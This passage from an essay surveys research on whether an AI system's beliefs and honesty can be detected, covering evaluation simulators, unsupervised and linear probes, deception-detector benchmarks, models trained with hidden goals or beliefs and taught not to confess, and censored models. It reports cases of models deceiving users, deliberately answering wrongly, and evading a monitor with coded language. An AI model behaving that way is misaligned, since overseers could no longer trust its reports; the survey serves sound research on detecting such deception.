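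A truthful answer, by contrast, has to match the facts, so an honest mistake is not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that is capable enough and observes enough to work out the answer. This suggests that rewarding true answers in training might produce an honest agent.

The plan runs into a problem called goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions if, on every kind of data used in training, the same policies are best for both. One example is an agent that learns to label computer code as correct or faulty, where a human engineer grades the labels and makes no mistakes on the training code.

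| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Agent that predicts the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code, sound | correct | "correct" | "correct" |
| Training code, obvious bug | faulty | "faulty" | "faulty" |
| New code, subtle bug | correct | "faulty" | "correct" |

Friedl and colleagues call the agent in the last column an evaluation simulator. The two agents may have identical, accurate beliefs, including about the subtle bug, and differ only in what they are trying to do when they answer. So a tester who doesn't know an agent's goal can't infer its beliefs from its answers.

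The paper's two main results concern "robustly capable" agents, which choose a best policy on every kind of data in question. The first (Theorem 5.1) applies when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, so that the agent's best guess at the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess at the truth. Every robustly capable agent is then dishonest, because agreeing with the evaluator earns more reward. The theorem covers agents that make a single decision, and it assumes that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves and that the decision affects the agent's utility only directly. Even then, it holds for almost all diagrams of this kind, not all.

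Theorem 5.2 applies when the evaluator is perfect on the training data but makes mistakes somewhere else. If the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable on the training data, it may produce an evaluation simulator. The table contains most of the proof. An agent with either goal earns full marks on the training code, so an indifferent strategy could produce either agent, and the two behave differently on the new code.

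This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. "May" allows for an honest agent by luck, and the result depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. Real training favours some agents over others, through the design of the network and the way the algorithm searches, and it might happen to favour honest ones. The abstract omits this condition and rules out any purely behavioural strategy that is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem does establish that marks on answers the evaluator can check provide no reason to expect honesty over simulation, so any such reason has to come from elsewhere in the training.

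Friedl and colleagues also simplify the problem. They assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that each question refers to one of them, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. A real network might have no variable that corresponds to "correct code", and they admit that it is then unclear what an honest answer would be. They also consider only questions about the values of variables, leaving out questions about what causes what.

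### What the text gives away

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, consider a supervisor who sees only a model's text. Suppose a user asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model should give the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. A policy that depends only on the question gives each response the same probability whether or not the study exists. To respond properly at least 90% of the time in both cases, it would have to state the conclusion with probability at least 0.9 and decline with probability at least 0.9. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so no such policy can meet a requirement above 50%.

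The second theorem covers models that can look things up. If checking an invented answer takes more resources than the supervisor has, the supervisor sees the same thing and gives the same reward whether or not the study exists. Training then can't teach the model to treat the two cases differently.

Mason and Anand call the behaviour they want "epistemic honesty", but define it as answering correctly or declining to answer. A model that sincerely believes in a nonexistent study fails their test. So their theorems are about accuracy, and only indirectly limit what a supervisor can learn about the model's beliefs.

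Their conclusion is also slightly bleaker than their experiments support. In four families of models, stated confidence tended to be higher for invented answers than for correct ones. As a sign of accuracy, it scored between 0.28 and 0.36, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A supervisor who knew this could reverse the ranking and score between 0.64 and 0.72, so the text carried some information about accuracy on these questions. The model's uncertainty over each next word, which the text doesn't show, scored 0.757.

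Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025) reach a more encouraging result on a different question. They prove in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* that, in current language models of the usual design, two different sequences of internal states can't produce the same text. But if the model has a system prompt (instructions from the developer) that the user can't see, several sequences of states can fit the same visible text. For example, a model secretly instructed to play a sceptical doctor might write the same sentence as one without those instructions.

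Testers should therefore insist on seeing the whole text, including hidden instructions. But even when the internal states are known, someone still has to decide which of them, if any, count as a belief that the code is faulty.

### Looking for beliefs by their consistency

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find such states without labels showing which statements are true. They reasoned that truth has a structure few other features share. If "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is wrong, so a probe that detects truth should give the two answers probabilities that add up to one.

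For each question they build two texts. One, x⁺, might be "Are cats mammals? Yes", and the other, x⁻, "Are cats mammals? No". They adjust the activations to remove the obvious difference that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". They then train a probe p, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, to make this loss as small as possible over all the questions:

*loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²*

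The first term penalises inconsistency, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. With p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the loss is 0.25, and if they are 1 and 0, it is zero.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, can achieve an equally low loss. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Set p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The first term becomes [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0. The second is the square of the smaller of h(q) and 1 − h(q), and one of these is always 0. So the loss is zero, the lowest possible, and the probe outputs h(q).

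| Question | A probe for truth: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | A probe for animals: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Can cats fly? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Every entry has a loss of zero. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected loss, extends this to imperfect probes. Any probe's loss stays the same if p is replaced with 1 − p on both texts of any chosen set of questions, so the probe can be made to give any pattern of answers.

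These proofs assume a probe that can compute any function. The actual probe takes a weighted sum of activations and maps it to a number between 0 and 1, so it can't express every feature, and training might happen to produce one that tracks truth.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments using film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probe was meant to classify each review as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and training runs that differed only in their random starting point gave different results.

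In the more worrying experiment, each review came with a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion. A model that can predict what people write probably represents what many different people think, and each person's opinions are about as consistent as the model's own beliefs would be. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding further consistency conditions would not solve this. They acknowledge that their probes might have been detecting only whether Alice's word matched the label at the end. The effect was also harder to produce in a model trained to follow instructions, where Alice had to repeat the opinion several times. Probes trained with correct labels did well throughout, but they require someone to supply those labels.

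### Many algorithms for one network

Other researchers start with an algorithm and try to show that the network carries it out, an approach called causal abstraction. They look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, such that changing the activations has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. This sounds stricter than probing, since it tests what the activations do as well as what they contain.

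The result depends on which maps researchers allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they describe as reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on how powerful the maps can be. Finding such a map therefore gives no information about the network. This is similar to Newman's objection to Russell, which concerned the physical world rather than networks.

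A powerful map from activations to beliefs can supply knowledge that the network lacks. A model's input text can be recovered from its activations, so a map could recover the sentence "Riga is in Latvia" and then look Riga up in an atlas. Its output would be highly accurate and would depend only on the activations, but it would be the same for a network that had learned no geography.

Méloux and colleagues find in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that several explanations can fit one network. Suppose, for example, that a network takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It might compute "a or b, but not both", or it might compute "a without b, or b without a". Both give the same output for all four possible inputs, but through different intermediate steps. If a specification mentions one of those steps, it matters which algorithm the network is running.

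### Restricting the maps

The natural reply is to limit how complex the maps can be. Most researchers already allow only linear maps, which rules out the atlas. Sutter and colleagues accept that this makes causal abstraction informative again, but only if networks are assumed to store information linearly. Without that assumption, researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in exchange for accuracy. Their choice can affect what they find. In the grid experiments, a more flexible probe recovered nearly twice as many squares as a linear one.

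Requiring probes to be linear doesn't leave a single candidate either, because the probes that followed Alice's opinion were linear. The requirement rules out contrived candidates, but another person's opinion is a natural thing for a network to represent.

### Assuming that the agent is competent

Observers can also make stronger assumptions about the agent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can recover a model of the environment from an agent's choices if the agent is good enough at achieving a wide enough range of goals.

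Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability 0.7. An observer tells it to press the button ten times and lets it aim for either of two results: that the door opens at most r times, or that it opens more than r times. A competent robot aims for the likelier result. The chance of more than 6 openings is 0.65 and the chance of more than 7 is 0.38, so the robot switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r goes from 6 to 7. The observer can infer from this switch, without seeing the door, that each press opens it with a probability between roughly 0.65 and 0.74.

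In general, for a transition with probability P, the error is at most

*√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P = 0.7 and n = 101, an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent still lets us estimate P to within about 0.09. A second theorem shows that we can learn nothing about P from an agent that pursues only immediate results.

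Richens and colleagues assume a finite environment with fixed rules, where every state can be reached from every other. They also assume that the agent observes the whole environment, has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

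The theorem's procedure recovers how the door really behaves, which a competent agent must have learned in some form. To get the agent's beliefs instead, Richens and colleagues assume that it does nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same procedure then returns that model, errors included. This is an attractive way to recognize beliefs, but it works only if the observer knows which goal the agent is pursuing. If a robot secretly wanted the door shut, the procedure would return the wrong beliefs. An observer can infer beliefs from conduct if the goals are known, or goals if the beliefs and the planner are known, but can't infer either from conduct alone.

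Even when we know an agent's goals, the evidence may not settle what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical system that chooses between two treatments. They assume that it correctly predicts the effects of both in the population it was trained on, and that it picks the treatment with the best expected result. They then ask whether it would make the same choice for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. They construct two internal models that give the same predictions for all the training data but different predictions for these patients.

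| Chance of a good result | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training population, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With the second drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With the second drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

No observation of the training population could reveal which model the system has. Bellot and colleagues therefore look for conclusions that hold under every model consistent with the data. In this example, the smallest advantage that treatment 1 could have over treatment 0 in the system's eyes is

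*P₁(fixed level, good result) + P₀(fixed level, bad result) − 1*

where P₁ and P₀ are the proportions of patients in the training population under each treatment. These are 0.4 and 0.2, so the advantage could be as low as −0.4, and an observer can't rule out treatment 0. If the drug's blood pressure had been common in training, the proportions might have been 0.8 and 0.7. The smallest advantage would then be 0.5, and every admissible model would favour treatment 1.

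### Requiring every candidate to agree

Engineers can apply the same idea to a specification. Instead of choosing one candidate for belief, they can require

*for every admissible candidate B, always: Asserts(p) implies B(p)*

Suppose researchers find two candidates in the network that labels code. B₁ tracks whether the code is correct, and B₂ tracks whether the engineer would think it is correct. The payment routine below contains a bug that the engineer would miss.

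| The system asserts | B₁ | B₂ | Sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The sorting routine is correct" | believes | believes | under both |
| "The login routine is correct" | does not | does not | under neither |
| "The payment routine is correct" | does not | believes | only under B₂ |
| "The payment routine is faulty" | believes | does not | only under B₁ |

Testers can pass the assertion about the sorting routine and fail the one about the login routine without deciding which candidate is the real belief. This is useful, and it may be enough for many ordinary assertions.

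The requirement doesn't allow the system to call the payment routine correct or faulty, so the system can comply only by saying nothing about it. This keeps the system silent on the questions where it knows more than the engineer, which are the questions that motivated the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

The requirement also needs a short list of candidates. If every feature that satisfies Burns's loss were admissible, then for any p, at least one candidate would classify p as false, and the system could never assert anything. Goals have the same problem. Even the thriftiest purchasing agent would violate a ban on wanting to overspend, because in one of the pairs that explain its behaviour, it is trying to overspend and failing.

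### Evidence that would narrow the candidates

Testers learn most from cases where the candidates disagree, and they can often create such cases. For instance, they could plant subtle bugs in sound code and show it to an engineer who doesn't know about them. A system that labels this code as faulty is not predicting that engineer, but it might still be predicting the people who planted the bugs. Each improvement in the evaluator rules out one candidate but leaves open the possibility that the system is predicting the improved evaluator. Theorem 5.2 still applies as long as anything can fool that evaluator, though the cases where the remaining candidates disagree may become rare.

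Similar tests work on probes. Farquhar and colleagues propose theirs as checks for any future method, and a probe that tracks the word "Banana" or Alice's opinion can easily be discarded. For the medical system, the most useful evidence would be how it treats patients who take the second drug. Failing that, testers could observe it in several different populations. Bellot and colleagues prove that this gives tighter limits than observing it in only one.

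Testers could also give the system that labels code a reason to act on what it takes to be true. They might let it choose routines for its own program, which would fail if a routine had a hidden bug, and have no engineer review the choice. If it tells the engineer that the payment routine is correct but avoids using it, B₁ guides its work and B₂ guides its reports. Testers could check this by editing each representation in turn and seeing whether the choice or the report changes. B₁ would then be the better candidate for the system's belief, and its report would be insincere. But a system that suspected a test could use the faulty routine anyway.

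## Can a tool that reads beliefs be tested without already knowing the beliefs?

A specification might count a system as believing p whenever a probe's reading is above a threshold. A tester can choose between two candidates for a system's belief by watching which one guides what the system does. Researchers who build belief-reading tools do something similar. They collect cases where they think they know what a network believes and check whether the tool agrees. The problem is how they know what the network believes in those cases.

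1. The specification uses the probe's reading in place of "believes".
2. The reading is evidence about belief only if the probe is faithful, meaning that it tracks what the network takes to be true and acts on.
3. To test whether the probe is faithful, testers need cases where they already know what the network believes.
4. They label those cases by looking at the network's behaviour or by using another tool.
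5. Whether behaviour or the other tool reveals the network's beliefs is itself in question.

The test therefore assumes part of what it was supposed to establish. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) argue in *Did you lie?* that anyone who builds a test for lie detectors has to show that the model in the test is lying, and that showing this is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that somebody knows how to catch in at least one setting, and these are probably the easier ones.

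Some tests are still useful despite this argument. When a model has no reason to mislead anyone, its answers about capital cities are decent evidence of what it believes about them. But nobody needs a special tool for those cases. The tool is for cases where a model's words and beliefs may differ, which is also where the labels are least reliable.

An engineer who tries to avoid the problem by defining belief faces the same dilemma as with the stock in Jackson's warehouse. If "Believes(p)" means that the reading is above the threshold, a proof of the sincerity requirement needs no linking assumption, and no experiment could count against it, but the proof is about a number computed from activations, not about belief. If the engineer designates belief independently of the reading, the linking assumption could be false and needs its own evidence.

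### Cases that are hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, examine the cases researchers have used to test detectors of strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Testing such a detector requires cases that can be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest. They argue that researchers lack these cases because each label depends on a claim about the model's beliefs and goals.

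Some deceptive behaviour involves no beliefs about anyone. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned just that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues call such automatic responses conditioned deception. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player expects the opponent to conclude. One way to tell which kind of deception the dog is using is to see what it does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably following a habit.

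The same question arises for language models. Researchers have trained models to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but such a model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A harder case is a model that was trained to summarise loan applications and rewarded for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to hide its reasons or acquired a reflex for harsher adjectives. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they say it would take further investigation to know. If a detector of strategic deception did not flag this model, nobody could tell whether the detector had failed.

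Role-play causes a different problem, because a model writing a liar's dialogue may not be lying, just as a novelist wouldn't be. In one case from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether the documents are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described itself snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who was most likely to write prompts like these, it very often named AI safety researchers or machine-learning engineers.

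Prompts can also change a model's beliefs instead of making it lie. Testers usually use a neutral conversation to find out what a model believes, then assume it still believes this when it says something different in another conversation. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. It then called itself Qwen, which looks like a lie. But when they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it usually still claimed to be Qwen. The same request nearly always made it drop a MASK character, and it also worked when the instructions had said "Pretend you are Qwen". They conclude that the plain instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini was honest, and a lie detector would be wrong to flag it.

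This conclusion is plausible, but it illustrates the circularity problem. The evidence for Gemini's belief is Gemini's other statements, and a model that was lying might also have kept repeating the lie.

### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues discuss five ways around these problems. One is to ignore intent and look for any statement the model believes to be false, which the sincerity requirement also forbids. In one test, a user said that the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help them make a bioweapon and told Gemma 3 27B to reply only with a letter. The model often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it had done so on purpose. It was hardly trying to deceive anyone, but it seemed to know its answer was false. Testers using this approach still have to know what the model believes, however. A model trained to make mistakes on cue might have come to believe that the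 cue changes the right answer. It is also unclear whether a line of fiction should count as false.

Another option is to take the labels from the model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label "deceptive" is fairly reliable. But a detector tested only on such cases may only be recognising talk of deception, and any deception the model doesn't write down is mislabelled "honest". In 2025 the most sophisticated known cases of deception still relied on written reasoning, though Smith and colleagues warned that more capable models might not need it.

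Researchers could also train a belief into a model, so that they know it is there. They would still have to check that the training had produced a belief, using the same methods as for any other belief. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they lose some of the evidence that it exists.

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents in realistic settings, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. But behavior in those settings also has more possible explanations. Mythos 5's fake reviewer account was much stronger evidence of deception than a false sentence in a quiz would have been, yet evaluators still couldn't settle whether the model believed its targets were real.

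The last workaround is to build a detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises to strategic deception. It might, and Smith and colleagues don't claim otherwise. But nobody could check without cases of strategic deception to test it on, and a developer would want some evidence that the detector works before halting a deployment because of its reading.

Even perfect labels might not be enough, because the lies might have nothing in common inside the network. A chess program can often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of another's way, without representing "discovered attack" anywhere. It may find each one by a separate search. If a network produced its lies in a similar way, a probe trained on some of them might not detect the rest.

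### What controls can rule out

Showing that a tool reads something other than belief is often easier than showing that it reads belief. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, did this for confidence, which is closely related to belief. They tested 30 combinations of five Qwen2.5 models and six question sets, three factual and three mathematical. For each question, they compared the model's stated confidence, how much its answers varied over ten attempts, and what a linear probe could read from its activations before it began to answer. They fixed their hypotheses in advance, along with four checks they called gates.

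| Gate | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | People agree with the automatic marking on at least 95% of 200 answers | 97.5% |
| Stated confidence | Three ways of asking give similar rankings, with correlations of at least 0.60 | 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25 |
| Probe | It scores at least 0.65 at some depth, beats shuffled labels and a classifier that sees only the question's words, and finds almost nothing at the network's input | 24 combinations passed in a follow-up |
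| Comparison of the 7B model before and after instruction training | Both versions state their confidence in a usable way | Not testable, because the earlier version used essentially two labels |

Stated confidence was a very poor predictor of whether the model would choose to answer. The model put its confidence at 90 or more out of 100 in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet it chose not to answer in 26.8% of those cases when a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two points. A specification that relied on stated confidence would have to define exactly how to ask the model for it.

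For anyone building a probe, the most useful comparison is with a classifier that sees only the words of the question. The probes predicted whether a model's ten answers to a question would vary more than usual. On factual questions, they could usually do this from activations only 5% of the way through the network. This is weak evidence that those activations already show whether the model will recall the answer, because in nine of the eleven factual combinations the classifier did at least as well as the probe at the depth where the probe first became useful. For one small model asked about well-known subjects, the classifier scored 0.882 and the probe 0.864, where guessing would score 0.5. Deeper in the network, the best probe beat the classifier in all eleven combinations, reaching 0.941 for that model. Choosing the best of 21 depths inflates the probe's score a little, but the later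 activations probably do contain information that the words alone don't provide.

Of the five preregistered hypotheses, the data contradicted two, failed to support one and partly supported another, and the last was untestable. The partly supported hypothesis was that probes become useful earlier for factual recall than for reasoning. It passed its original test only marginally, and the clearer result came from the 21-depth follow-up, which Ghosh and colleagues designed after seeing the first results.

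The probes could be tested without already knowing the model's beliefs because they predicted something observable, which was whether the model's answers varied. This also limits what the probes can establish about belief, since a model could give the same answer ten times without believing it.

Lie detectors need a further control because researchers often obtain lies by instructing a model to lie, so a probe might detect the instruction instead of the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tests this with inserted responses that state no value. The instruction makes no difference to whether these responses are lies, but the probes still distinguished which instruction the model had received. On the model's own responses in a game, the probes did not rank actual lying consistently. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on personas whose views contradict the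 facts. One of these probes, trained on bare factual statements, can perform poorly when the statement appears in a conversation.

A probe that passed all these controls might still be tracking what most educated people think. The controls rule out bad probes, but testers need other evidence to choose among the rest.

### Beliefs that researchers plant

Planting a belief or a mistake in a model gives researchers more control over the labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In arithmetic, the models learned to label a sum true in Bob's prompts if its first digit was one too high, as in 23 + 41 = 74.

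On Alice's prompts, the right answer is also what the model is about to say, so a probe trained only on them could learn to track either. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts, where the two differ, shows which it learned. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the right answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the new questions were also harder than the training questions. This is good evidence that a model can contain the right answer while giving a wrong one. It is weaker evidence about belief, because the labels record whether the sums are right, and the model may simply have learned to give wrong answers when a prompt mentions Bob.

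Researchers later planted goals as well. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and trained it not to confess. Cooney and colleagues rank the Marks team's check on this goal among the strongest in the literature, because the model also acted on reward-model biases that the researchers had kept out of its training.

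In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its runs. Adding the most effective tool, which uses another model to write many pieces of text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On models trained with documents, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time with that tool. Most of the tool's advantage disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and then received a stronger form of training against confessing.

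Tools that use activations showed a similar pattern. On average they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on models trained with conversations. A tool's score therefore depends on how researchers planted the behaviour, and nobody knows which method, if any, resembles how a model would acquire a secret in ordinary training.

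People who plant a behaviour in a model can see that behaviour, but whether a model believes a planted fact is harder to establish. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts, one at a time. Their most successful method was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents written as if the fact were true. One fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. To test whether the model believed this, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its recent training had included something false, and had another model argue with it over four turns.

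Plausible facts mostly survived these tests, but absurd ones were fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The activations for planted facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world also differed from those for genuine knowledge. A probe could therefore do well on such facts by detecting signs of the planting, and might fail on beliefs the model acquired normally.

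Slocum and colleagues use probes as one test of whether a planted fact has become a real belief. That is reasonable for their purpose. But if researchers kept only the facts that passed and used them to evaluate a new probe, they would be testing it on cases that another probe had helped choose.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available models with planted secrets and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The team trained 13 new models from two Qwen models that reason in writing. Some of these believe that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, such a model reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine endings, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. On questions unlike those in training, the models with a planted belief about the user's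 gender used it 60% of the time when built on one Qwen model and 78% when built on the other.

Cooney and colleagues then tested several lie detectors. The scores below are medians of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it leaves unflagged. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
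|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using its replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, scoring 0.82. But it had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had removed any training example whose reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief.

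The other scores may have dropped because training produced lies that these tools can't detect, or because it turned some of the denials into reflexes, in which case they aren't lies and the labels are wrong. As a check, Cooney and colleagues gave the original models the gender secret in their instructions. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on these models, so the training probably lowered its score, which is consistent with either explanation.

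### Knowledge that censorship hides

Some models hide knowledge without having been trained to do so for a test. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests two Qwen3 models with 90 questions on such subjects. It compares their answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, and checked by another model.

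The censored models sometimes gave true answers, which suggests that they had the knowledge. Further training of the smaller model gave stronger evidence. Over ten attempts at each question, it conveyed 26% of the facts before the training and 73% after. The training used examples of honesty that had nothing to do with the censored subjects, so it could hardly have taught the model the facts, and the model must have had most of them already.

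Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways of detecting the false answers, again measured by balanced accuracy.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The censored model judges it as if another model had written it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The censored model says whether its own last answer was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

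A censored model can apparently recognise its own falsehoods quite well when it doesn't have to admit to them. The smaller model's score of 34.4% means it confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

The probes learned from pairs of identical sentences, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. In each pair, one instruction had asked for accurate information and the other for false information, so the probes could have learned to detect only the instruction. But they also succeeded on false answers about Tiananmen Square, which nobody had instructed the models to give. This suggests that the probes detect more than the instruction. The evidence is mixed, since the probe for the larger model also flagged 43% of that model's truthful answers.

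The best judge was GPT-4.1 mini, which had no access to the censored models' beliefs but could do well just by knowing the history. The labels mark whether an answer is true, so this test can't distinguish a tool that reads beliefs from a good fact-checker. To separate them, researchers would need cases where a censored model sincerely believes the official version. The data may include some, because even after the honesty training the smaller model contradicted 20% of the facts more often than it stated them. But it could equally have still been concealing those facts.

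### How people improved thermometers without knowing the true temperature

The best reply to the circularity argument is probably the history of thermometers. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang asks how anyone could have tested early thermometers. Evenly spaced marks on a mercury thermometer are correct only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. To check this, an experimenter would have had to compare the mercury's volume with the true temperature, but could find the true temperature only with a thermometer.

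People first judged temperature by touch. The thermoscope, a tube of liquid that rises and falls but has no scale, earned some trust because it mostly agreed with what they felt. But if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in a bowl of lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The thermoscope gives a single reading, and people came to trust it over their hands. Experimenters then added fixed points, such as the boiling point of water. When they found that the temperature of boiling water varied more than expected, they used the steam above it, which was steadier. Each standard relied on an earlier one and then helped to correct it, a process that Chang calls epistemic iteration.

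In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He required only comparability, meaning that thermometers of the same type should agree in the same conditions. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers that started at different pressures agreed much better, so Regnault preferred them. Lord Kelvin later used a theory of heat to define temperature without relying on any particular substance, and physicists used the theory to correct the air thermometers.

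Researchers can do much of this with belief probes. A model's plain answers in ordinary conversations can serve as a rough starting standard, as touch did. To test comparability, researchers could train one probe on cities, another on medicines and a third on word meanings, then check whether the three agree about new statements, which nobody needs to label. Ghosh and colleagues used a test of this kind when they required three ways of asking for confidence to agree, and stated confidence failed it.

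Regnault could assume that a thing has only one temperature at a time. A model might not have a single belief about a bridge if it gives different answers in English and French, or when playing two different characters. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing probes on one instance of the model at one moment. The probes also need different sources of error. Regnault varied the glass because it was a likely cause of error. Three probes whose labels all came from reference works would probably agree with each other even if they tracked what reference works say instead of what the model believes.

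It is also risky to extend a scale beyond the range where people can check it. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them, then converted his scale to Fahrenheit. He put the melting point of cast iron at nearly 18,000°F, when it is a little over 2,000°F. Other experimenters exposed the mistake by using several unrelated methods, whose results agreed much better with each other than with his. Researchers can calibrate a belief probe on honest answers to settled questions, but a lie that a model tells for its own reasons may fall well outside that range. The fall from 0.85 to 0.52 in Cooney and colleagues' results could be a failure of this kind.

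Physicists eventually developed a theory of what temperature is, but no comparable theory of belief exists for neural networks. The success of thermometers doesn't guarantee that "belief" names a single quantity. An AI system might also adapt to being measured, unlike the things whose temperature we measure.

### What would break the circle

How much evidence a tool needs depends on how people use it. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector will be useful as one auditing tool among many, even if it only picks up general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that it will support claims such as "this model does not believe that it has goal G" with a probability of at least 95%. A specification that uses a reading in place of "believes" needs a detector that fulfils the strong hope, which Cooney and colleagues consider well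 out of reach for current methods.

Smith and colleagues suggest one test that needs no label for any individual statement. Two equally capable models, one of which has a lie detector, play a game that rewards skilful lying. Without the detector, each should win about half the games, so a higher win rate with it would show that it helps. In Werewolf, a detector could seem to work by recognising which players are werewolves, who have more reason to lie, rather than by detecting lies. It should therefore also help in games it wasn't designed for, and it should help more than reading the other player's written reasoning does. Success would show that the detector is useful, but not which of its readings are correct.

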